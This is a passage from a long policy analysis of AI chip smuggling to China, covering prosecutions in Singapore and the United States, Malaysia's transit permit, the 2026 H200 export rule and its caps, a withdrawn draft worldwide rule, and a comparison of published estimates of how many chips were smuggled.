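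On July 1, 2026, Singapore brought further charges against all four people and charged four companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports that police had by then seized or frozen more than $56 million in assets, presumably in Singapore dollars. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the server makers of wrongdoing. The charges allege that the suppliers were deceived.

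### Malaysia: a permit for sending chips onward

Malaysia appears as a transit country in the California and Florida cases, and as the next known stop for the servers in the Singapore case. On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025).

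The ministry used a "catch-all" power over goods that are not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods, and said it was reviewing whether to add the chips to that list. Baker McKenzie explain that the power applies when someone knows or has reason to believe that the goods could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) also says the directive covers chips that may be used in activities involving such weapons. The ministry's announcement that every shipment needs a permit therefore seems to go further than the power allows, and an exporter of chips for an ordinary data center might have grounds to challenge a refusal.

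The permit gives Malaysian officers a reason under their own law to hold a shipment that might previously have concerned only the United States. It doesn't limit the number of chips entering Malaysia or stop a data center there from renting them to Chinese customers. A smuggler who declares servers as generic computer parts won't apply for a permit, so customs officers still have to find the chips.

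### What the cases had in common

In all three American cases, the accused bought chips through companies in the United States, where a sale to a domestic customer needs no license. Money came from China, and the accused hid the real destination. Each participant in the trade could see only part of this. A server maker might know that ALX had ordered H100s without knowing who had paid ALX, while a bank could see the payment but not what was shipped. Investigators could combine the server maker's and the bank's information, but usually long after the chips had left.

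| Case | Alleged period | First arrest or charge | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Possibly a sentence of a year and a day for one defendant, June 2026 |
| Florida | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | Government seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s, May 2026 |
| Gatekeeper: Hsu | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty plea in October 2025 | Sentencing set for February 2026 |
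| Gatekeeper: Gong and Yuan | From at least November 2023 | November 2025 | Both pleaded not guilty |
| Singapore | 2023 to February 2025 | February 2025 | Further charges, July 2026 |

ALX allegedly operated for almost three years before the arrests, and Gong and Yuan for about two. The Florida group made its first export about a year before its members were in custody. These intervals overstate how long the schemes went unnoticed, because agents often watch a group before arresting anyone, but they are still long compared with the few weeks a shipment from Malaysia to China might take. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by radio, points out that investigators have had to reconstruct diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later.

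### Whether a limit per customer would have stopped them

License Exception LPP would have let each foreign customer receive about 1,700 H100s a year. Most of the alleged quantities in the American cases were close to that number or far below it. The estimates in this table come from Epoch AI.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Yearly allowances needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | 0.9 |
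| Florida, completed exports | 126 | 0.07 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1.04 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | 3.3 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | 5.9 |

The figures for Singapore are rough, since they equal the value of the servers divided by exactly $25,000 per chip. Hao Global's total exceeds one annual allowance by 76 chips, but its exports were spread over two calendar years, so even a single foreign customer could have received them all within the limit.

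The American defendants would have had little reason to use the exception. Chips counted toward its limit when they were exported to a foreign customer, not when a company in Tampa or Houston bought them. An exporter who describes H100s as computer parts doesn't report any TPP, so the shipment isn't added to any customer's total. A limit could have stopped these sales only if it had also applied to purchases inside the United States, where thousands of ordinary businesses buy the same servers.

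The limit might have made a difference only in Singapore. Li's alleged purchases in 2023 would have required four separate companies. Aperia's spanned parts of three calendar years, so two unrelated companies could have made them by spreading out their orders. Without such companies, the buyers would have had to apply for licenses.

LPP's certificate would probably not have deterred the accused, because they had allegedly already lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore's prosecution is based on those alleged lies, and it might have been based on a false certificate in the same way.

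### What court records can't show

These cases are a poor sample of the smuggling trade. American prosecutors can most easily arrest people who live in the United States, and they have better records of goods that leave from there. If a broker in Malaysia buys servers that come directly from Taiwan, prosecutors may have no records and no defendant they can arrest. US front companies may be prominent in the 2025 cases more because investigators could find them than because most of the chips went through them.

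Court papers are also an uneven source for the number of chips smuggled. Prosecutors need to prove only particular illegal exports, so they don't have to count every chip a group handled. Some of their totals include shipments that agents stopped. An indictment gives only the prosecution's account, and a plea agreement is negotiated.

Epoch AI argues that smuggling is still easier to detect than to intercept, because a smuggler caught once may leave records of many earlier deals. ALX's shipping records are an example. Allowing for this, Epoch AI guesses that public allegations cover about a quarter of all diverted computing power, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

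The cases announced in 2026 were much larger. In March, prosecutors accused a Supermicro cofounder of organizing a $2.5 billion scheme, part of which was under way by the spring of 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reported an arrest in October, and PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported another indictment in December. Most of the smuggling that prosecutors alleged in 2026 did not appear in the court filings of 2025.

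## January to March 2026: a cap tied to US sales, and a draft rule with tiers by order size

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, one of the chips in the Operation Gatekeeper smuggling case. BIS put the policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of that chip's sales for use in the United States. By March, officials had also drafted a worldwide rule with stricter conditions for larger orders, but the Commerce Department withdrew it without publishing it.

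### Which chips qualify

BIS previously presumed it would deny applications to send 3A090.a chips to China. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth ("total DRAM bandwidth") below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| | H200 | AMD MI325X | B200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | about 20,900 | about 36,000 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 | below 6,500 |

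The limits are only slightly above the MI325X's figures, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably chose them to allow that chip and the H200 while excluding Nvidia's newer Blackwell series. In its summary of the rule, BIS also restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States, but the regulation itself doesn't include this condition.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's data center in a third country. Tencent would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for Shenzhen than for Singapore, although US officials can inspect a building in Singapore more easily.

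Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The detour also helps enforcement, because shipments from the United States need a US export declaration and shipments from Taiwan normally don't.

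### How the cap works

The cap is in TPP, but for a single product, counting chips gives the same result. The cap depends on US sales from the product's launch to the date of the license application. In this invented example, a manufacturer applies three times and ships everything it is allowed to.

| Application | US sales since launch | Maximum for China and Macau | Already shipped there | Still allowed |
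|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| July 2026 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| July 2027 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

Between January and July 2026, American customers buy another 200,000 chips, which allows another 100,000 to be sold in China. The American customers then switch to a newer model, so the allowance stops growing. It never shrinks, because past sales still count even after the buyers scrap their chips. One Chinese company could receive all 400,000 chips.

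A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. The cap therefore discourages manufacturers from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limits. It also applies to each product separately, so China could receive up to half as many H200s as American customers had bought, and up to half as many MI325Xs as they had bought.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep the destination country's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. The cap helps with this but does little to prevent diversion, because it would allow the same number of chips whether they went to a well-guarded data center or to a company that planned to resell them to a military laboratory.

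### Who can verify the figures

BIS can check shipments to China against export declarations. It has much less information about American sales, which require no declaration. Nvidia knows how many chips it has delivered to server makers for American orders, but may not know whether they stayed in the country. If an American cloud company installs its H200s in Malaysia, they shouldn't count toward the US total.

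Smuggling could raise the cap. In Operation Gatekeeper, straw buyers allegedly told sellers that the chips were for American customers. If a manufacturer counted 2,000 such chips as domestic sales, it could lawfully ship 1,000 more to China, on top of the 2,000 smuggled there.

The wording is also open to dispute when several companies sell the same chip. Each applicant has to show that total exports are within the cap, but a server maker can't see its competitors' shipments. BIS receives all the applications and could add them up. It promises to confirm the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate," but doesn't specify them.

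License applications are normally confidential, so outsiders can't check whether sales stay within the cap. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees on request. Congressman Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren made one such request, demanding records on the planned chip sales, according to Meeks's office. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the same law to publish licensing data.

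### Conditions against diversion

An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and that no company on the Entity List will take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. It must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) calls the certification requirements stringent, but how much they demand in practice varies widely.

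The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The list could reveal a military contractor that planned to rent the chips. But nearly all of a Chinese cloud company's customers are in China, and many will sign up only after the chips arrive. The regulation includes no instructions for keeping the list up to date.

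Cloud companies also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Read literally, this condition would stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing an open model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS would find the condition hard to enforce, because finished weights don't reveal which chips produced them.

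The condition on physical security is much weaker, because the exporter has to describe the buyer's security but the H200 rule sets no minimum standard. The AI Diffusion Rule would have held large data-center operators to detailed standards. The H200 rule also requires no reports after delivery, although BIS can add conditions to individual licenses.

Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. This would catch an exporter that tried to pass off B200s as H200s, but it would not stop a buyer in Shanghai from reselling its H200s.

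### Licenses granted and chips delivered

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved about a quarter of them, or 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If most were H200s, that is roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, which falls within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for all computing power diverted to China through 2025.

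Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists the approvals for four buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The list is separate from BIS's definition of a military end user, so selling to a listed company doesn't automatically violate the January rule. Still, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon judged these buyers differently.

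In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's MI325 chips counting toward the same total. That cap equals 1.19 billion TPP, about 44 times what License Exception LPP would have allowed a customer elsewhere in a year. Alibaba's approvals equal the cap, and those for Tencent and its subsidiaries are double it, so BIS may have applied the cap informally and counted part of Tencent as a separate customer. However, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, puts the limit at 100,000 H200s per company.

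The speed of the approvals also drew criticism. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says the records include requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales to Chinese companies. If the committee is right, front companies also tried to enter the licensed trade. Its wording leaves open whether these firms had smuggled anything and whether BIS approved the requests.

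Few of the approved chips had reached China by the summer. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government was limiting the trade more than BIS was, withholding approval for large imports to protect domestic chipmakers and reduce dependence on American technology. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, but regulators wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, such as in Hong Kong.

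By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to sources cited by Reuters. A server with eight such chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so running all 600,000 would take some 750 megawatts before cooling. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says Hong Kong can't supply the power.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 each, that is only 96,000 chips, and Kessler's testimony makes large earlier sales unlikely. Server makers may have exported some of the chips under their own licenses, or the estimate may be too high. Kress said on November 17 that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She gave no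 reason and did not say whether they would resume.

### Would lawful sales reduce smuggling?

Lawful sales could take customers away from smugglers. In 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling. A licensed H200 should also be cheaper than a smuggled one. If Nvidia charged $25,000 and passed on the whole tariff, the buyer would pay $31,250. At the 30 to 50% markups reported in 2025, a smuggled chip would cost between $32,500 and $37,500. The licensed buyer would also get a warranty and technical support more easily.

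BIS did not rely on this argument. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler justified the sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". At a House hearing that January, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that the chips could advance China's AI and military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Mast said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

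The benefits would also go mainly to large companies. A military laboratory can't get a license, and a small startup may not meet the conditions, so both would still need another source. Even a company with plenty of H200s might want smuggled Blackwell chips, since a B200 has more than twice the TPP. Licensed sales could therefore reduce H200 smuggling but have little effect on demand for newer chips.

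Licensed chips could also end up on the black market. A Chinese company that receives 75,000 H200s could sell a few hundred to an unlicensed buyer in China. The sale would be an unlawful in-country transfer, but customs officers would have no chance to find the chips, because they would not cross a border. American investigators would have to learn of the sale from records or witnesses in China.

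Lawful sales also make smuggling harder to recognize. Until 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data center was strong evidence of an illegal export. Now an investigator has to trace the individual chip, for example by comparing its serial number with the exporter's records. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes two H200 cards that a Chinese university bought in October for 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) each. The procurement notice alone doesn't show whether the cards came from a licensed shipment.

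Beijing kept most of the chips off the mainland, so the events of 2026 are not enough to determine how a large lawful supply would affect smuggling. The price of an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled in the year to late October, according to a quote in the same article. One quote is weak evidence, but it suggests that lawful deliveries had not satisfied demand. Someone who could move chips from Hong Kong to Shenzhen might therefore earn a large profit. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips went to the licensed user, the move might break only Chinese rules.

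### The draft worldwide rule

While BIS was opening a route for sales to China, officials were considering tighter controls for most other countries. On March 5, 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft rule that would have required licenses even for close allies, which the AI Diffusion Rule had largely exempted. The same tiers, based on order size, would have applied to companies in Germany and Malaysia.

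Tom's Hardware reports that the lowest tier covered up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The GB300, then a recent Blackwell model, performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 60,000 TPP. The table takes the other tiers from Alper and Nellis, and its conversions assume that all the tiers counted GB300s.

| Number of chips | TPP at the upper limit | H100-equivalents | Conditions under discussion |
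|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 60 million | 3,800 | License possible; exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented clustering |
| Up to 100,000 | 6 billion | 380,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | 12 billion | 760,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | None | None | Investment in American data centers, or security guarantees |

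The lowest tier would have allowed 2.2 times as much computing power as LPP's yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP. Alper and Nellis don't mention a period over which purchases would be added up, so a buyer might have been able to place several such orders in a year. But LPP did not require exporters to monitor the chips or buyers to install special software.

Both conditions addressed weaknesses in the earlier rules. Nvidia had said in 2024 that it could not track its products after selling them. Under this draft, it would have had to track chips sold in small orders to avoid needing a license for them. The software was meant to stop buyers from linking their chips to others into a larger cluster, as several companies could have done with their LPP allowances. The restriction would have been useful only if buyers couldn't remove it.

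Alper and Nellis describe some tiers by the size of an installation and another by what a foreign firm wanted to buy, so it is not clear what the draft counted. Under a limit per installation, a company could have split its chips among several buildings. It is also unclear whether officials meant chips or computing power. The appliance company that obtained 2,400 H100s through Malaysia would have exceeded a limit of 1,000 chips. But if the tiers measured computing power, its order would have fit within the lowest one, because it came to only 38 million TPP, equal to about 630 GB300s.

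Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent chips from being diverted to China and make large AI supercomputers more secure. He objected that it applied too broadly, which suggested to him that the Trump administration wanted leverage over its allies. The top tier supports his concern, because a foreign country's investment in American data centers does nothing to keep its own chips from being diverted. A requirement for security guarantees is easier to justify as protection against smuggling.

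The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new rules but denied they would resemble the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. It wanted to follow its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in which both countries had promised to invest in the United States.

The department withdrew the draft on Friday, March 13. A government website recorded the withdrawal and the end of a review by other agencies, but gave no reason. An administration official said only that the rule was a draft and the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official cited by Reuters said the proposal never got beyond an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither statement explains why the department withdrew a draft it had already sent to other agencies.

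Three days later, the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose packages of AI technology for export, as Fudan University (2026) reports. While officials continued to work on other export rules, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still order any number of GB300s without a license.

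## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, so researchers have estimated the total. The three best-known estimates have medians of 18,000, 140,000 and 660,000 chips, but much of the difference comes from what each one measures.

All three use Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher chooses a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of dealers. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. Half the results lie above the median, and a 90% interval contains the middle 90% of them. The interval depends on the chosen ranges, so if the true number of dealers lies far outside its range, the result will be wrong no matter how many times the computer repeats the calculation.

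### The forecast of October 2023

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) appeared a week after BIS announced its ban on the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Fist, who also wrote the 2025 paper on smuggling, had little evidence. Their best guess was that hundreds of banned chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. They also estimated how many could get through each year if people linked to China made a concerted effort.

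They simulated smuggling through many small shell companies and through a few cloud providers set up as fronts. The median estimate for the cloud pathway was 18,000 chips a year, with a 95% interval of 1,600 to 200,000. Grunewald and Fist later restated the overall forecast as a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024.

The forecast's weakest point was that it assumed a concerted smuggling effort and didn't account for the chance that nobody would attempt one. CNAS presented the figures mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible. It argued that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, so even the low end of the forecast was worrying. At the time, developing a leading model took thousands or tens of thousands of chips.

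CNAS also proposed a way to measure smuggling directly. BIS would keep a register of exported chips, pick some at random and ask the owners to produce them. The number of checks needed is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of chips abroad, N the number of missing chips that BIS wants to be able to detect, and p the required confidence. If 10,000 of 1 million chips were missing, 229 checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. The method would fail if owners could pass off other chips as the missing ones, as smugglers did with copied serial numbers in 2024. Without such a register, later researchers had to rely on journalists, dealers and prosecutors.

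### The estimate for 2024

By June 2025, much more reporting was available. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The result depends mostly on how many dealers sold banned chips in China and how many chips each one sold. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 dealers, and Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could be half or double that. The middle column below shows the geometric mean of the low and high values, which is not from their paper.

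| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 38 | 75 | 150 |
| Chips per dealer per month | 17 | 130 | 1,000 |
| Chips per year | 7,800 | 117,000 | 1.8 million |

The middle values alone come close to the published median. The rest of the model covers one to ten cloud providers acting as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist thought there was a 20% chance that smugglers had used both pathways on a large scale in 2024, a 75% chance that dealers were the only major pathway, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

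The number of chips per dealer is the weakest input. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, dealers sold an average of about 200 chips a year, which is the very bottom of the estimate's range for this input. Seventy dealers at that rate would sell only 14,000 chips. The middle of the range is nearly eight times as high, which is defensible because journalists had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few dealers making deals that large could outsell all the small ones. But Grunewald and Fist concede that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

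Grunewald and Fist also estimated dealers' stock from their advertisements. On Baidu Tieba, an online forum, sellers who gave a quantity advertised an average of 1,200 chips if they sold servers and 400 if they sold single cards. These averages imply a stock of about 100,000 chips across all 132 listings the search had found. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and the estimate is of stock in December rather than sales over a year.

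The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40%. Their share of the computing power for running finished models was lower, at 6%, because the H20s that China bought legally are better suited to that work.

### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It estimated the total in two ways, from the number of chips diverted and from the number resold. The two figures should in principle agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China.

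The first method estimates the total from known cases. Suppose that journalists and prosecutors have reported 1,000 chips as smuggled and that 80% of them actually were, which leaves 800. If only a quarter of all smuggled chips are detected, the total is 800 divided by 0.25, or 3,200. The total would be 8,000 if 10% were detected and 1,000 if 80% were.

Epoch AI's list of cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two allegations account for 89% of that computing power. One is the scheme that prosecutors say diverted $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers (141,000 H100-equivalents). The other concerns some 50,000 chips (111,000 H100-equivalents) that Nvidia initially couldn't find when it inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Neither figure is certain, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that between none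 and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. The table shows the same calculation with the midpoints of these ranges.

| Step | Small example (chips) | Epoch AI's cases (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the known cases | 1,000 | 282,000 |
| Discount the two uncertain cases | – | 191,000 |
| Multiply by the accuracy of reports (80%) | 800 | 153,000 |
| Divide by the detection rate (25%) | 3,200 | 612,000 |

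Epoch AI also used ranges for these inputs and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 191,000. Epoch AI puts the upper end of the detection rate range at 80% in its main text but 60% in a note.

The weakest assumption in Epoch AI's estimate is that known cases cover 25% of the smuggling, because the number of undetected cases can't be worked out from the known ones. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on studies of other offenses, which found that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The rate for chip smuggling could easily differ from both. If large schemes are easier to find than small ones, the known cases may cover much more than a quarter of the trade, since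 two large schemes dominate them. But investigations often stay secret for a long time, so an estimate made in April 2026 would have missed some cases from 2025.

The second method uses the number of dealers in China and their sales. Epoch AI took most of its ranges for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist. For 2025 it used a wide range of 20 to 200 dealers, because reporters had given fewer counts that year. It also raised its upper estimate of sales per dealer for April to July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumed that dealers handled about 82% of the chips and scaled up the total. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

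To combine the methods, Epoch AI repeatedly drew one result from each and averaged them, giving more weight to the first method because it rests on specific cases. Averaging raises the median. For example, if each method gave totals of 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million with equal probability, each would have a median of 500,000, but the averages of the nine possible pairs would have a median of 650,000. Averaging also makes extreme totals rarer, since the average would be 300,000 only if both methods gave 300,000.

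Combining the two methods gives an interval that starts at 290,000, although each method alone allowed for lower totals. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but five cases appear in both lists, and both methods draw on the same few newspaper investigations. A lower limit nearer 200,000 would be easier to defend.

The claim that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power also depends on how many chips China obtained by other means. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or domestically produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones makes the smuggled share 35%. The share would be about 20% at the low end of the interval for smuggled chips and 57% at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

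### How much the estimates really differ

| | CNAS forecast | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Forecast, assuming a concerted effort | Estimate | Estimate |
| Period | One year | 2024 | All years through 2025 |
| Unit | Chips | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| Median | 18,000 (cloud pathway only) | 140,000 | 660,000 |
| Interval | 1,600 to 200,000 (95%) | 20,000 to 800,000 (90%) | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90%) |

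The choice between counting chips and counting H100-equivalents matters more each year as chips become more powerful. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as more than two, so the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case come to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written after the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, gives a separate estimate for 2025 to compare with Epoch AI's. It used a simulation similar to that of Grunewald and Fist. The next table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the medians for each year.

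| | Other estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The headline figures of 140,000 and 660,000 differ almost fivefold, but the estimates differ by only about 25% when compared for the same year and in the same unit. The gap grows to about 50% in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed a larger share of newer chips. Both gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in each estimate.

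These three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk used their figure for 2024 as its starting point. A mistake about sales per dealer would affect all three. Individual cases can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the news about Supermicro.

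The 2023 forecast is less than a tenth of the later estimates for 2024. Its condition of a concerted effort doesn't explain the gap, since reporters and prosecutors have since described several such efforts. Timing probably explains part of it, as Allen's industry sources saw large operations smuggling H100s by early 2024, only months after the forecast. The rest depends on sales per dealer. If 70 dealers had each sold only the reported average of 200 chips, the total of 14,000 would have almost matched the forecast. But three of the dealers on Epoch AI's list allegedly handled about 9,200 chips between them, so a total that low for the whole trade is hard to believe.

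### Later estimates and new evidence

Epoch AI later looked for smuggling in customs statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide the shipment, but the importer can declare it because buying the chips is legal in China.

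If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, it would amount to about 100,000 chips at the price per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case. That is roughly a fifth of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 chips for all routes. The statistics can also differ without any smuggling, for instance if China counts servers made in Malaysia that arrived through another country. But they do not depend on dealers' claims or a guessed detection rate, so they are a useful check on the other methods.

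New claims about Megaspeed could lower or raise Epoch AI's estimate. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Leaving out its chips would lower the total in the simplified calculation above from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also cites an allegation that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies, which is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list. If the allegation is true and the shipments are mostly separate from the known cases, the detection rate in April 2026 was probably lower than 25%, or the total was higher than 660,000, or both.

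Grunewald concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's estimates imply a similar share, with 452,000 H100-equivalents smuggled and about 1 million rented abroad, out of a total of 2.8 million. Smuggled chips make up 25% of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, somewhat less than Epoch AI's figure of a third. ChinaTalk's 90% range for smuggled chips, 193,500 to 1.345 million, is probably too wide. ChinaTalk added the lower limits for 2024 and 2025 to get the bottom of the range and the upper limits to get the top, but both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

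The highest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure in December. The estimate comes from a commercial model that tracks the production and destination of AI chips.

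Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, but the number depends on the type of chip. That much power would run 1.2 million H100s in eight-chip servers that draw 10 kilowatts each. It would run only 860,000 B200s, because their eight-chip servers draw about 14 kilowatts, but those B200s would have the computing power of nearly 2 million H100s.

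Both results are well above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year. If smuggling had continued in 2026 at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, Epoch AI's total would have reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by November, which is closer to the SemiAnalysis figure but still below it.

In September 2026, C4ADS instead counted only chips that it could find in trade data and six months of Chinese government records. It considers its total almost certainly too low. Such a count can confirm that smuggling occurs, but it helps little in choosing between estimates of 300,000 and 1 million chips.

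### Nvidia's denials and the replies

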